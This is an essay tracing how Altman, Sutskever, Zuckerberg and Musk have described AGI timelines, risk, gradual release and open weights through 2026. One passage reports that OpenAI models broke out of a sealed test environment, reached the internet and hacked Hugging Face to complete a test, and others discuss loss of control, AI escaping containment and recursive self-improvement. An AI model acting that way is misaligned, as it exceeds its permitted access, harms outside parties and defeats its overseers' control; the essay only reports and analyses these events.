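In March 2023 Altman asked Fridman which of four scenarios was safest. AGI might start next year or in 20 years, and the takeoff, the period of rapid improvement that follows, might last one year or ten. Both men chose an early start and a slow takeoff. The Singju Post's *Transcript of Lex Fridman Podcast with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman* quotes Altman calling this "the most likely good world" and saying that OpenAI made its decisions with it in mind. He was "very afraid of the fast takeoffs", and thought a slow one would be harder to achieve if AGI came later. People who hold this view usually reason that computing power would accumulate in the meantime, so whoever found the missing method could immediately use it on a huge scale.

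The argument is convenient for a company that wants to move quickly, because it treats speed as a safety measure. Altman didn't predict a date when he spoke to Fridman. He said that researchers were still missing important ideas and that he didn't know what they were.

Two months later, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever wrote in *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) that it was "conceivable" that within ten years AI would exceed expert skill in most fields and do as much productive work as one of the largest corporations. That implies a date of 2033 and sets a clear threshold, but the word "conceivable" commits them to very little.

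A year after their first interview, Fridman asked Altman when humanity would build AGI. Altman disliked the question but didn't want to dodge it. He expected that by the end of the decade, and possibly somewhat sooner, there would be "quite capable systems" that people would find really remarkable. He then added a condition, according to the Lex Fridman Podcast transcript: "If we could look at it now." People might have adjusted to the systems by the time they arrived, and it is hard to see what would have proved the forecast wrong.

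### "AGI in 2025"

The date most often attributed to Altman for the arrival of AGI, 2025, comes from a filmed interview in November 2024. Garry Tan, the head of Y Combinator, asked him what he was excited about in the coming year. Altman said "AGI", and then that he was going to have a child, which excited him more than anything ever had. Short clips of the exchange made his answer look like a prediction that AGI would arrive within 14 months.

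Altman's answer was a quip, and a historian should leave it out of any list of his forecasts. Reading it as a prediction of AGI in 2025 isn't absurd, since the question did concern the year ahead. But Tan had asked what excited Altman, not what would happen, and a person can be excited in 2025 about something due later. Altman gave no threshold or probability, and the rest of the interview is evidence against that reading, including his earlier remark that AGI would still take a huge amount of work. Two months later, he publicly denied that OpenAI was about to release AGI.

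In January 2025 Altman wrote on his blog that OpenAI was confident "we know how to build AGI as we have traditionally understood it". He attached the year 2025 to a smaller claim nearby, that the first AI agents might "join the workforce". His confidence about the method was a change of view, since in 2023 he had told Fridman that he didn't know which ideas were missing.

### From 2030 to no forecast at all

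In September 2025 Altman told the German newspaper Die Welt that he would be "very surprised" if by 2030 there were no "extraordinarily capable models that do things that we ourselves cannot do". Fortune (2025) called this his boldest prediction yet about when AI would surpass human intelligence. He had given Fridman the same date 18 months earlier, but he was now predicting more capable models, and with more confidence.

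This forecast came true more than three years early, at least in mathematics. By September 2026 an unreleased OpenAI system had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. In Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026), Altman says he did not expect that so soon. But he had told Senra that he once expected GPT-4 to upend the software industry immediately, which it didn't. He has underestimated how soon models would gain new abilities and overestimated how quickly they would change the economy.

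Altman's long interviews of 2026 contain few dates. On Invest Like the Best that summer, he said AGI was very close. 龙 also reports a more specific forecast, that robots would have their "ChatGPT moment" in two to three years, which implies the summer of 2028 or 2029. OpenAI also had a testable goal for 2026, to automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher. According to ThePrint, OpenAI says its Astra model has met that goal, but this is the company's own assessment.

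Altman talked mostly about the singularity, the point at which AI-driven change outruns people's ability to follow it. In an interview released on July 25 by the podcast Relentless, he said, "We're now, like, in the singularity", according to ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026). In his newest long interview, released on December 6 by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz on The a16z Show, he agreed that "we are on the eve of the singularity", according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Sam Altman says the singularity is near*. Taken literally, the singularity moved from the present into the future in four months while AI kept improving, so he evidently uses the word to describe a mood. On Relentless he had also said that progress was one continuous curve with no single moment of ignition.

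In the December interview, Altman said that in 2000 people could predict 2020 fairly well, and that in 2020 they could more or less see 2025, but that he could not say with confidence what would happen in 2029. Fifteen months earlier he had been nearly certain about 2030, but only about the minimum to expect. He still expected AGI as soon as before, but he no longer trusted his intuition about what models much smarter than people would do.

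### How he describes the danger

Altman's warnings stayed close to the 2015 baseline until mid-2023. That January he said that if AI went badly it would be "lights-out for all of us", a remark quoted in the headline of *Sam Altman, the maker of ChatGPT* (Bove, 2023). In March he acknowledged to Fridman that there was some chance of AI killing everyone. In May he joined other technologists in a public statement that put the risk of extinction from AI on a par with pandemics and nuclear war (Bove, 2023, *Sam Altman and other technologists warn*).

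Ten months later Fridman asked Altman whether he was afraid of losing control of AGI. "That is not my top worry as I currently see things," Altman said, adding that he had worried about it more in the past and might again. Fridman then mentioned an AI escaping its box and connecting to the internet. Altman called that a "theatrical risk" and said very smart safety researchers had got stuck on it, which crowded other serious risks out of the discussion. He still treated the risk as real, calling the problem super hard and saying OpenAI had great people working on it. Altman's emphasis had changed from how bad the outcome could be, in the May 2023 statement, to what needed attention first, in this March 2024 answer.

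For the next two years he mostly named other dangers. In October 2025 he was more worried about AI persuading people by accident than about a deliberate takeover, according to Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*. In 2026 he turned to the concentration of power. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) says a good future is "not guaranteed" and raises the prospect of a future in which a few people hold the power. On Relentless he described the central struggle as AI authoritarianism against freedom, and the summary in 凤凰网科技 presents this as the biggest current risk. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears* (2026) reports much the same worry from his August interview with Senra.

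In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a sealed test environment, reached the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to get material for completing the test. In 2024 Altman had described the idea of an AI escaping its box as theatrical, but in September 2026 he told Fortune that this incident was OpenAI's biggest single wake-up call. Loss of control became a leading topic of his interviews again.

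The Relentless episode fits this account badly. Altman said in the episode, released days after the disclosure, that the singularity would be "hugely positive, awesome for the world". ABC News treated the remark as made after the hack, but he may have recorded it earlier, so it may not have been a response to the incident.

| When and where | What he expected | What worried him |
|---|---|---|
| 2015, blog and conference | No date | Superhuman AI, as probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence |
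| March 2023, Fridman | No date; an early start and slow takeoff as the safest path | "Some chance" that AI kills everyone; a fast takeoff |
| May 2023, essay and statement | Better than experts in most fields by 2033, "conceivable" | Extinction |
| March 2024, Fridman | "Quite capable systems" by about 2030, possibly sooner | Much besides loss of control |
| September and October 2025, Die Welt and Cowen | Models that do what people cannot by 2030; "very surprised" otherwise | Accidental persuasion |
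| July 2026, Relentless | Already "in the singularity" | Control of AI by a few |
| September 2026, Axios and Fortune | A "sobering" next generation of models | Models that people cannot control or monitor |
| December 2026, The a16z Show | "On the eve of the singularity"; no confident view of 2029 | AI that improves itself without limits |

Altman expressed fear of a fast takeoff in both the first Fridman interview and the latest one. In December he said that his confidence in pressing the button on "full RSI" without harm to people was "not super-high". RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better versions of itself, and it is the usual explanation for a fast takeoff. Unlike in 2023, he now thinks that people can start this process or soon will be able to. He had hoped that short timelines would bring a slow takeoff, but they have not been enough to guarantee one, or he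 would not need to ask for limits.

### Releasing models gradually

Altman's main safety method in 2023 was to release imperfect models early. He told Fridman that people outside OpenAI found strengths and weaknesses that its staff could never have found alone, and that society needed time to adjust. "We want to make our mistakes while the stakes are low," he said. He did not think theory alone could make AI safe, because researchers had done much of the formative safety work before anyone believed in large language models. The only way he knew to solve the problem was to learn early and limit how often people had to get it right the first time.

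Gradual release still left time for testing, and OpenAI spent months testing GPT-4 after finishing it the previous summer. But the argument for gradual release depends on the stakes being low. Once a model can do serious damage during a test, before any customer has used it, releasing it in order to learn becomes much harder to justify.

By 2026 Altman was drawing that conclusion. The Next Web's *Altman sells startup optimism days after warning of ‘sobering’ AI* reports that he told Axios on September 3 that "from here on, we are going to be paced by" progress on alignment and safety. Twelve days later, in the interview with Fortune, he said that OpenAI should not train or release a model without a credible case that people could control and monitor it, and that the company had already paused training runs to strengthen its safeguards. This is a change of view, and the Hugging Face incident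 is a good reason for it. In 2023 he had also wanted alignment to improve faster than capability, but he thought OpenAI would learn to make a model safe by releasing it, rather than having to show that it was safe first.

### From an international agency to a pact between labs

Altman has wanted outside limits on AI companies for years, but he has changed his mind about who should set them. AI Business' *OpenAI Founders Warn AI ‘Superintelligence’ is Like Nuclear Power* reported that the May 2023 essay proposed a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency. In March 2024 he told Fridman that no company should make these decisions and that governments needed to "put rules of the road in place". He expected people like the investor Marc Andreessen to accuse him of seeking regulation to protect OpenAI from competitors, and said he was "willing to be misunderstood there".

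On November 30, 2026, Altman and Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, in which they ask the frontier labs to agree on limits to how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve. They argue that an AI vastly beyond human understanding "may also be beyond our control", even if it is perfectly aligned (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). They would rather never build superintelligence than surrender that control.

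Three and a half years earlier the same two men, with Sutskever, had argued that stopping superintelligence would be "unintuitively risky and difficult". They said the benefits were too large, the cost of building it fell every year and more and more groups were trying, so even a global surveillance regime might fail. The new proposal is easier to carry out, because a few labs can agree on a pace without preventing superintelligence forever. But falling costs and new competitors would also weaken a pact between today's leading labs.

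Altman proposed measuring the limit partly by perplexity, according to the translation of the December interview in 凤凰网科技. Perplexity shows how well a model predicts text. If it gives probability *p*ᵢ to each of the *N* words that actually come next, then

perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*ᵢ).

A perplexity of 10 means that the model is as unsure, on average, as someone choosing among ten equally likely words. Better models score lower, so a limit on intelligence would set a minimum perplexity. But perplexity measures a single model, and in the same interview Altman called swarms of thousands of cooperating agents a new dimension of progress. Labs could stay within the limit and still get much more capable systems by running more copies. This may be why he also tied the limit to safety tests.

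Press reports differ on whether Altman was asking for a law. Sanders (2026), in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*, wrote that he wanted governments to impose the limit, and quoted him: "we are going to need limits". Stanciuc has "we are going to need common limits", and the Chinese translation also refers to a limit common to the industry. Altman said he was talking to other labs and was fairly optimistic about an agreement. Leaving out "common" makes a pact between companies look like a call for regulation. He did want governments to lead in one area, searching for flaws in the encryption that protects the internet, because it bears directly on national security.

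### Jobs

Altman's long-term view of work has changed little. In 2023 he told Fridman that people would always want status, drama and a feeling of usefulness, and would find new things to do in a much richer world. He pointed out that chess had never been more popular, decades after a computer beat the world champion. Fortune (2026) reported that he still called himself "not a long-term jobs doomer" but expected "a painful adjustment" over the next few years. In July he predicted that people in a world with superintelligence would be busier than before.

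His sales pitch has changed more. In June 2026 he and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that automating everything would be "unfulfilling" and dangerous, according to The Executive Brief's *Sam Altman and Jakub Pachocki warn*. In October he told John Collison that the industry had not explained well why the technology's benefits were worth its possible harms. In *Why Sam Altman is against a single superintelligence* (Cheeky Pint, 2026), he imitates an unconvinced listener who hears about a new industrial revolution and concludes, "I will have no job". By December he was comparing the future to the Renaissance instead, which sounds friendlier but doesn't change the forecast for jobs.

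### One fear, two hosts

Altman discussed what frightened him about AI in two interviews in the autumn of 2025, and these interviews allow a fair test of whether his message depends on the audience. In September he talked to Tucker Carlson, a political broadcaster with a mass following, and about five weeks later to the economist Tyler Cowen, in front of a conference of people who study technological progress.

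According to Roytburg (2025), in *‘I haven’t had a good night of sleep since ChatGPT launched’*, Carlson wanted to see an anguished Altman and got one after about half an hour of guarded answers. Altman told Carlson that he lost the most sleep over small decisions about how ChatGPT behaves, because hundreds of millions of people talk to it. He described to Cowen the danger of accidental persuasion, in which a model that everyone uses unintentionally shifts what people believe.

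The fears Altman described to Carlson and Cowen are nearly the same. In both, the harm comes from small effects on a very large audience, without malice. The tone changed with the host, so Carlson's listeners heard a confession and Cowen's heard a hypothesis about society. Two months before the Carlson interview, the comedian Theo Von had also gotten Altman to speak uneasily about this fear. *Sam Altman reveals his fears for humanity* (Lichtenberg, 2025) quoted the line "No one knows what happens next" in its headline.

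### Does he tell each audience what it wants to hear?

Critics think that Altman tailors his message to his audience. An AI safety researcher who commented on a draft of his 2023 essay about planning for AGI found that he had reworded sentences to fit more people's views but had not changed his own views on the main disagreements. The Next Web made a similar point about September 2026, when Altman promoted AI as a wonderful tool for founders four days after warning that the next models would be "sobering for everybody".

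He had said both things to Axios, so a difference in audience can't explain that contrast. The two remarks also don't contradict each other. They match the two halves of his 2015 joke, which put the end of the world and great companies in the same sentence. He does vary how much he emphasizes each. A reader who saw only the warning or only the promotion would misjudge him badly.

The December interview is the best evidence against the critics. In 2024 Altman had named Marc Andreessen as someone who would attack him for wanting rules, yet he argued for limits on AI on the show of Andreessen's own firm, Andreessen Horowitz. He softened the message for his hosts by calling himself "a natural-born tech accelerationist" who had come to this conclusion with regret. The co-host Ben Horowitz then admitted to some concern about the speed of progress too, so the hosts were less hostile than they might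 have been.

Altman's defenders can also reply that his central claim, that society should meet AI in gradual steps, has not changed with his audience since 2023. That is true of most of the record, and he still wants the public to see how fast models are improving. But in December his hosts raised a proposal from Dwarkesh Patel, who had begun campaigning on the subject of his own interviews. Patel wanted the purest form of gradual release, in which labs would give the public access to their models before using them to automate AI research. Altman shared the aim but doubted that the proposal would work, and said that limits on self-improvement seemed "more important to me than just saying that everybody gets to use the models" first.

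## Ilya Sutskever's few long interviews

Sutskever gives far fewer long interviews than Altman. In three of them, the hosts asked him much the same questions. Fridman interviewed him in 2020 and Patel in March 2023, both while Sutskever was OpenAI's chief scientist. Patel interviewed him again in November 2025, when Sutskever was running Safe Superintelligence (SSI). In the Fridman interview, Sutskever refers to "our systems of January 2020", which dates the recording to about that month. Other recordings include The Robot Brains Podcast's *Ilya Sutskever explains the origins of deep learning*, also from his years at OpenAI.

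| Question | 2020, OpenAI | March 2023, OpenAI | November 2025, SSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| What drives progress? | Data and computing power | Data and computing power, and understanding results | New ideas, tested on big computers |
| What is missing? | "Maybe another small idea" | Reliability | Reliable generalization |
| When will AI match people? | No date | Declined to give a number | 5 to 20 years, for learning as well as a person |
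| How can people make it safe? | Give it a drive to help humans flourish | Combine several kinds of test and inspection | Make it care about sentient life, limit its power, show it to the public early |

In 2020 he said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that data and computing power had changed the course of all deep learning, the training of large artificial neural networks. As an example, he described a network that OpenAI researchers had trained to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. When they enlarged it from 500 cells to 4,000, one cell began to track whether the review was favorable. His theory was that a network starts to learn meaning once it is large enough to have capacity left over from spelling and grammar. He also said that deep learning had gone further every year, even though people kept thinking it had peaked.

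By 2023 he was more specific about the limits. He told the Dwarkesh Podcast that AI resembled a self-driving Tesla, which seems to do everything but still needs to become much more reliable. He also expected training data to run out eventually, though he said there was still plenty. He called new ideas important, but thought understanding existing results mattered even more. Patel titled that chapter of the interview "New ideas are overrated", which goes further than anything Sutskever says in it.

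### Research, scaling and research again

In November 2025 Sutskever divided the recent history of AI into periods. From 2012 to 2020, researchers tried many things to see what worked. Then, because of GPT-3 and the scaling laws, everyone focused on putting more data and computing power into pre-training. Companies loved this low-risk way to invest because they knew a bigger model would be better, whereas a research team might find nothing. He dated the end of this age of scaling to 2025, because data is finite and he doubted that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything. The next period would be "the age of research again, just with big computers".

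He asked for error bars on those years but didn't say how wide. Of the later summaries, *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025) gives them as "plus or minus a few years", while 机器之心's *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026) leaves them out. The difference matters because the age of scaling lasted only five years.

Sutskever defined these periods in retrospect, and the 2020 interview is a useful check on them. He gave it at the very end of what he later called the age of research, yet he already spoke as if he believed in scaling. He summed up GPT-2 as a matter of making the model bigger and giving it more data. His dates therefore match the rest of the industry's adoption of scaling more closely than his own.

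The later boundary is also unclear. By 2025 labs were spending heavily on reinforcement learning. Sutskever first described this as a new type of scaling, then said he "wouldn't even call it scaling" and preferred to ask whether it was the most productive use of the computers. If a lab improves a model with a new training method and ten times the computing power, the improvement could belong to either age in his scheme.

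### High scores and poor generalization

Sutskever's main argument in 2025 began with the puzzle of why models did very well on hard tests while their economic impact lagged far behind. As an example, he described asking a model to fix a bug. The model introduces a second bug, and when told about that one, it brings back the first.

Sutskever suspected that the way companies choose training tasks was partly to blame. In pre-training they use all the text they can get, but for reinforcement learning they have to design the tasks, and they want good scores on release day. So they take inspiration from the tests, probably without meaning to. This would do little harm if models generalized well, meaning they could apply what they learned to unfamiliar problems. He thinks they generalize "dramatically worse than people".

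Sutskever compared two students. One practices competitive programming for 10,000 hours, memorizes every technique and becomes one of the best. The other practices for 100 hours and also does very well. Patel agreed that the second would probably have the better career, and Sutskever said that models are like the first student, only more so. The comparison describes the difference well, but Sutskever didn't explain it. When Patel asked what the second student had been doing before those 100 hours, Sutskever said only that such people have "it", and that he had known one as an undergraduate.

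One possible explanation is that evolution gives people a head start. Sutskever accepted this for sight and movement, which human ancestors needed for millions of years. But mathematics and programming are too recent for evolution to have prepared people for them, and people still learn them robustly from few examples. He concluded that people probably have a better general method of learning. His conclusion is plausible but not certain, because mathematics may draw on much older abilities, such as a sense of space.

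Part of that method may be what researchers call a value function, a running estimate of how well things are going. A chess player who loses a piece knows that something went wrong without waiting for the end of the game. A teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours partly because of a similar sense. Sutskever had read about a man who lost his emotions through brain damage and then took hours to choose his socks. This suggested to Sutskever that emotions are part of the human value function. But he didn't think this was the missing piece. He said a model can do anything without a value function that it can do with one, only more slowly.

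When Patel asked what the missing principle was, Sutskever said he had many opinions, but that "circumstances make it hard to discuss in detail". Nobody outside SSI can therefore assess the most important part of his argument.

### Whether he reversed himself

The 2023 interview is now titled "Why next-token prediction could surpass human intelligence", which seems to contradict all this. A token is a word or part of a word, and language models learn by predicting the next one. Patel asked whether a system that imitates people could ever outperform them. Sutskever answered that predicting text very well requires understanding the people who wrote it, including their thoughts and feelings. He said a good enough model could then predict what someone much wiser than any real person would do.

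In 2023 Sutskever was mostly discussing how capable a model trained on human text could become, and in 2025 how efficiently and reliably models learn. These are different questions, because a model could surpass people in many fields and still need far more examples than they do. He had also said in 2023 that the current approach would go "really, really far" but was quite likely not the final form of AGI. Two years later he made a similar prediction without the enthusiasm, saying that the approach would "go some distance and then peter out".

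However, his assumption that a model could imagine a person wiser than anyone in its training data weakened, because this requires generalizing well beyond that data, an ability he found lacking in 2025. In 2023 he also hoped that reliability would emerge in larger models, but by 2025 he thought it depended on a principle that the industry had not found.

Sutskever's clearest reversal, on self-play, gets much less attention. In 2020 he expected self-play, in which AIs improve by competing with one another, to be one of the ideas needed for AGI. In 2025 he called the traditional form too narrow, good mainly for skills such as negotiation and strategy. He thought self-play was still used in other forms, such as having one model check another's work for mistakes.

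### Five to twenty years

Patel asked in 2025 when there would be a system that can learn as well as a human and then become superhuman. "I think like 5 to 20," Sutskever said, and confirmed that he meant years, which implies a date between November 2030 and November 2045. He gave no probability. In 2023 he had refused to give a number for AGI, remarking that optimists who work on a technology tend to underestimate how long it will take. There is therefore no earlier date from which to measure a change in his forecast.

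Even the middle of his 2025 range of 5 to 20 years is uncertain. When he was asked in 2023 how much of the economy AI would make up by 2030, he said that his error bars were "in log scale", meaning that he was thinking in multiples. If he was also thinking in multiples in 2025, the middle of his range is √(5 × 20) = 10 years, or late 2035. Otherwise, it is the ordinary average of 12.5 years, or the spring of 2038.

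Sutskever's threshold, a human-like learner, also differs from AGI as other speakers define it. He imagines a superintelligence that starts out like a brilliant, eager 15-year-old who knows little and then learns to be a programmer or a doctor on the job. His use of "AGI" changed between interviews. In 2023, he said that an average college undergraduate was an AGI, to show how ambiguous the term was. In 2025, he said that "a human being is not an AGI", because a person lacks a huge amount of knowledge and has to keep learning.

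### From a straight shot to showing the AI

SSI began in 2024 with a plan to build safe superintelligence without releasing any products first. When Patel asked whether this was still the plan, Sutskever said, "Maybe." He still liked being free of day-to-day competition, which forces companies into difficult trade-offs. But he thought superintelligence might take a long time, and he now saw more value in putting powerful AI in front of the public. He added that even under the original plan, he would release the superintelligence gradually.

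His reason differs from Altman's, which is that companies learn from early mistakes. Patel made a similar argument to Altman's, noting that airplanes and the Linux operating system became safer because people used them and fixed the failures. Sutskever accepted that gradual release was necessary but put more weight on how hard AI is to imagine. He said that reading an essay about what AI will do doesn't compare with seeing an AI do it. He thought even most AI researchers couldn't really imagine very powerful AI, so "you've got to be showing the thing".

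He said he had changed his mind over the past year, after SSI's founding. The change was partly a return to an older view. In 2020 he had defended OpenAI's decision to release GPT-2 in stages, starting with a small version, so that people could see how others used it. He may therefore have changed his mind more about SSI's plan than about the principle of gradual release.

Sutskever also predicted that once AI felt powerful, governments and the public would want to act, rival companies would work together on safety, and the companies would become "much more paranoid". A year later, the evidence is mixed. Altman and Brockman's call in November 2026 for shared limits on superintelligence fits the prediction closely. But Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause on its own nine months earlier, and SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform*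 (2026) describes many of SSI's peers as having lowered the bar on safety.

Sutskever told Patel that he had predicted cooperation between rivals in a talk about three years earlier. In the 2020 recording, he said that AI companies should gradually build trust because "we're all in it together". This gives his claim some support, though it was more a hope than a forecast. Finding the talk would show whether he made the prediction.

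### Care for sentient life

In 2020 Sutskever wanted an AGI that would enjoy helping humans flourish, as parents enjoy helping their children. He suggested that developers could train a separate system to learn human judgments about many situations, then use that system as the value function of a more capable AI. In his ideal world, AGI would be like a company's chief executive and humanity like the board, able to fire it by pressing a reset button.

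His 2023 answer was more about checking than about goals. He wanted to use a lot of computing power to search for bad behavior, and to have a small, well-understood network examine a large one. He also wanted the "degree of alignment" to keep increasing faster than the models' capabilities. Altman had used the same phrase in an interview with Fridman released two days earlier, so it was probably company language and is better evidence about OpenAI than about either man.

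In 2025 he proposed building an AI that is "robustly aligned to care about sentient life". He thought this might be easier than making an AI care about humans alone, for two reasons:

- The AI will itself be sentient.
- Minds understand others with the same circuits they use to understand themselves, because this is efficient, and empathy grows out of it. Human empathy for animals is an example.

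Patel objected that most sentient beings would eventually be AIs, perhaps trillions of them, with humans a tiny fraction. An AI that cared about all sentient beings equally might have little reason to leave people in charge. Sutskever conceded that care for sentient life might not be the best criterion, but he still wanted it on a short list of ideas for companies to consider. He also said that capping the power of the strongest superintelligence would help a lot, though he didn't know how to do it.

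Both of his reasons are open to doubt. In 2020 he had said only that it was possible for AI systems to be conscious, and he gave Patel no evidence that it was certain. Understanding others doesn't guarantee caring about them, since a good poker player models opponents to beat them. Sutskever admitted that human empathy for animals may not be strong enough. He also said that people might not like what a very powerful system did if it pursued even a sensible goal single-mindedly.

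He feared that in the long run everyone would have an AI that earns their money and argues for them in politics, while they only read its reports. His answer was for people to become part AI, so that they would understand what their AIs understand. In 2023 he had called this "very tempting", but by 2025 he said he didn't like it.

### What three recordings can show

Three recordings can disprove a claim that Sutskever always or never held a view, but they are too few to show a trend. Hassabis, who gives interviews far more often, moved his date for AGI years later and then back again. Sutskever could have changed his mind just as much between interviews, and the recordings would not show it.

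The gaps between his interviews also coincide with major events. The first gap, of just over three years, includes the releases of GPT-3 and ChatGPT. The second lasted 32 months and includes Altman's removal and return, Sutskever's departure from OpenAI and the founding of SSI. He may have lost faith in scaling before he left, which could be a reason he founded a different kind of company, or afterwards, when the new view suited the company he already had. The interviews don't show which happened first, though his deposition and emails cover some of those months.

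Comparing the interviews in pairs helps a little. Sutskever had the same employer in 2020 and 2023, so a new job can't explain the differences between those interviews. The 2023 and 2025 interviews had the same host, but both his employer and the technology had changed, and a historian can't separate their effects.

机器之心 notes that SSI published no research for two years, and that for a long time a few interviews with Sutskever were the only public account of its work. Outsiders therefore had no papers or other material from SSI to compare with what he said.

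### A founder's interest and the record since

SSI needed the age of scaling to be over, because it had little chance if success depended on having the most computing power. When Sutskever spoke to Patel in 2025, SSI had raised $3 billion in total, while Patel cited estimates that OpenAI spent $5–6 billion a year on experiments alone. Sutskever replied that rivals spend much of their money on serving customers, but Patel's figure already excluded that. He then argued that rivals spread their research over many projects, and that SSI had enough computing power to prove its ideas.

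Sutskever made much of his argument before he stood to gain from it. At OpenAI, which depended on language models, he said that data would run out and that the current approach was probably not the final one. In 2020 he said that small groups could still make important discoveries without huge computers, although building useful systems would take a lot of computing power. In 2025 he added that a hundredfold increase in scale would not transform AI. This claim helps SSI the most, so it needs the most outside evidence.

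In July 2026 SSI made a deal with Nvidia for about ten times as much computing power, and Nvidia also invested in the company. Sutskever said that SSI had "research that is worthy of scaling up". This is consistent with what he told Patel, that new ideas need only moderate computing power but the best systems need much more, and it shows that SSI also hopes to scale something eventually. SiliconANGLE reported that the company had by then raised more than $7 billion without releasing a notable model or paper. A month later, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported that investors were thought to be pressing for a product. One of them, Gavin Baker, said the first model was about to launch, while Sutskever stayed silent.

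In 2020 Fridman asked Sutskever what would convince him that neural networks can reason. He said that if a system proves an unproven theorem, "it's hard to argue you don't reason". Models from other labs have since passed that test. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #196*, reported that Anthropic's Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem about prime numbers. Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the computer-checkable proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000.

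This is strong evidence against the idea that models merely cram for tests, because nobody could have trained Claude on the answer. It is weaker evidence on whether models learn as efficiently as people. A computer can check a proof, so developers can give a model a clear reward for a correct one, but Sutskever's complaint was that people learn well without such rewards.

Progress also shows no sign yet of petering out. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #195*, wrote that if trends continue, AI able to do all remote work might or might not arrive within a year. Sutskever's earliest date for a human-like learner is four years away. The forecasts use different thresholds, and both could be right if models can do every remote job while still learning less efficiently than people.

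## Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk on open weights and risk

Zuckerberg and Musk have both talked about releasing models with open weights, which means anyone can download the trained parameters and run or modify the model. Both men usually call this "open source", though Meta and xAI don't publish their training data. Readers can check whether a company has released a model, but they can't score Sutskever's forecast before 2030.

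### Zuckerberg's case for releasing Llama

Patel published his first Dwarkesh Podcast interview with Zuckerberg in April 2024, on the day Meta released Llama 3. Zuckerberg told him that concentrating AI in a few hands could be as dangerous as spreading it widely. He was especially worried about an untrustworthy government or company having a much stronger AI than anyone else.

His second argument was about security. He imagined a hacker who could travel back a year or two, knowing every security hole found since. That hacker could break into almost anything, and a very intelligent AI might find the same holes by itself. He thought open-source software had made banks and hospitals safer, because many people look for its flaws and everyone gets the fixes. If good AI were just as widespread, an attacker with a weaker model would usually fail against a system protected by a stronger one.

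Patel asked whether biological weapons worked the same way, and Zuckerberg said he wasn't sure everything did. Patel had also pointed out that people can remove a model's safety training once they have its weights, and Zuckerberg replied, "That's true." He suggested leaving some dangerous knowledge out of the training. His security argument is weakest for biological weapons, because a vaccine takes much longer than a software repair, which engineers can often finish in days. Meta also can't recall weights that people have already downloaded.

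The third argument was commercial. Apple and Google decide which features Meta may offer on phones, and Zuckerberg didn't want a few AI companies to have the same control over what he could build. He also expected savings. After Meta published its server designs, suppliers standardized on them, and the lower prices saved the company billions of dollars. If outsiders found a way to run Llama 10% more cheaply, Meta could save billions again.

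In April 2025 Zuckerberg told the Dwarkesh Podcast that a company has full "control of your own destiny" only when it builds its own models. He doubted that rivals would keep releasing weights if Meta stopped, citing Android, Google's phone software, which he said had become increasingly closed. He also worried that a model from a country like China could carry that country's values or plant weaknesses in the code it wrote. French testers had once told Meta that an early version of Llama sounded like an American who had learned French.

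### The conditions he attached

Zuckerberg told Patel in 2024, "I haven't committed to releasing every single thing that we do." During the interview, he gave three reasons Meta might keep a model closed.

| Reason to keep a model closed | His words in April 2024 | Who can tell whether it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | "some qualitative change in what the thing is capable of" | Meta, and outsiders if it publishes its tests |
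| Meta no longer benefits | He would release a $10 billion model "as long as it's helping us" | Meta |
| The model is what Meta sells | "Maybe the model ends up being more of the product itself" | Anyone who looks at Meta's products and prices |

When Patel asked for an example of a qualitative change, Zuckerberg said what mattered was whether Meta could mitigate a harm, and that he couldn't list every harm in advance. Patel said he wished Meta would write down what would stop a release, as other labs had. Zuckerberg called this a fair point about existential risk, but said he was more concerned with present harms such as fraud and violence.

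He sounded less conditional when he talked about investors. He told Patel that the Romans had thought of peace as a short rest between wars until the emperor Augustus showed them it could last. He said investors made the same mistake about open source, assuming it was only a pause before Meta made its models proprietary. In an essay that July, he wrote that Meta was "committed to open source AI". Someone who had read only the essay could reasonably have expected Meta to keep releasing its best models.

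### What Meta released

On July 30, 2025, in Meta's *Personal Superintelligence*, Zuckerberg wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". In *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful’*, Nolan (2025) took this as a shift and a sign that Meta might scale back its releases. Siegler commented, "Bye bye open source."

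Zuckerberg had stated the safety condition 15 months before the letter, so the letter was less of a change than it seemed. But in 2024 he had added that he was optimistic Meta could keep releasing models "for the foreseeable future", and the letter included no similar statement. His view of the technology had also changed. In 2024 he thought a runaway process of improvement was unlikely, but in the letter he wrote that Meta's systems had begun to improve themselves, slowly but undeniably.

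Meta launched Muse Spark on April 8, 2026. The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model* reported that it was also the company's first AI model without open weights. Fortune (2026) described the model as mainly an in-house tool "at least for the moment." Zuckerberg wrote on the day of the launch that the Muse family would include new open-source models, according to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026).

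Those models began to arrive four months later. On August 10 Meta released Muse Glimmer, which is small enough to run on a personal computer, and promised the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, which Fortune (2026) described as Meta's most advanced model on the market. Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026) reported that the weights would come "in the next few weeks". Meta released them as Muse Spark Open on October 15, more than nine weeks after promising them.

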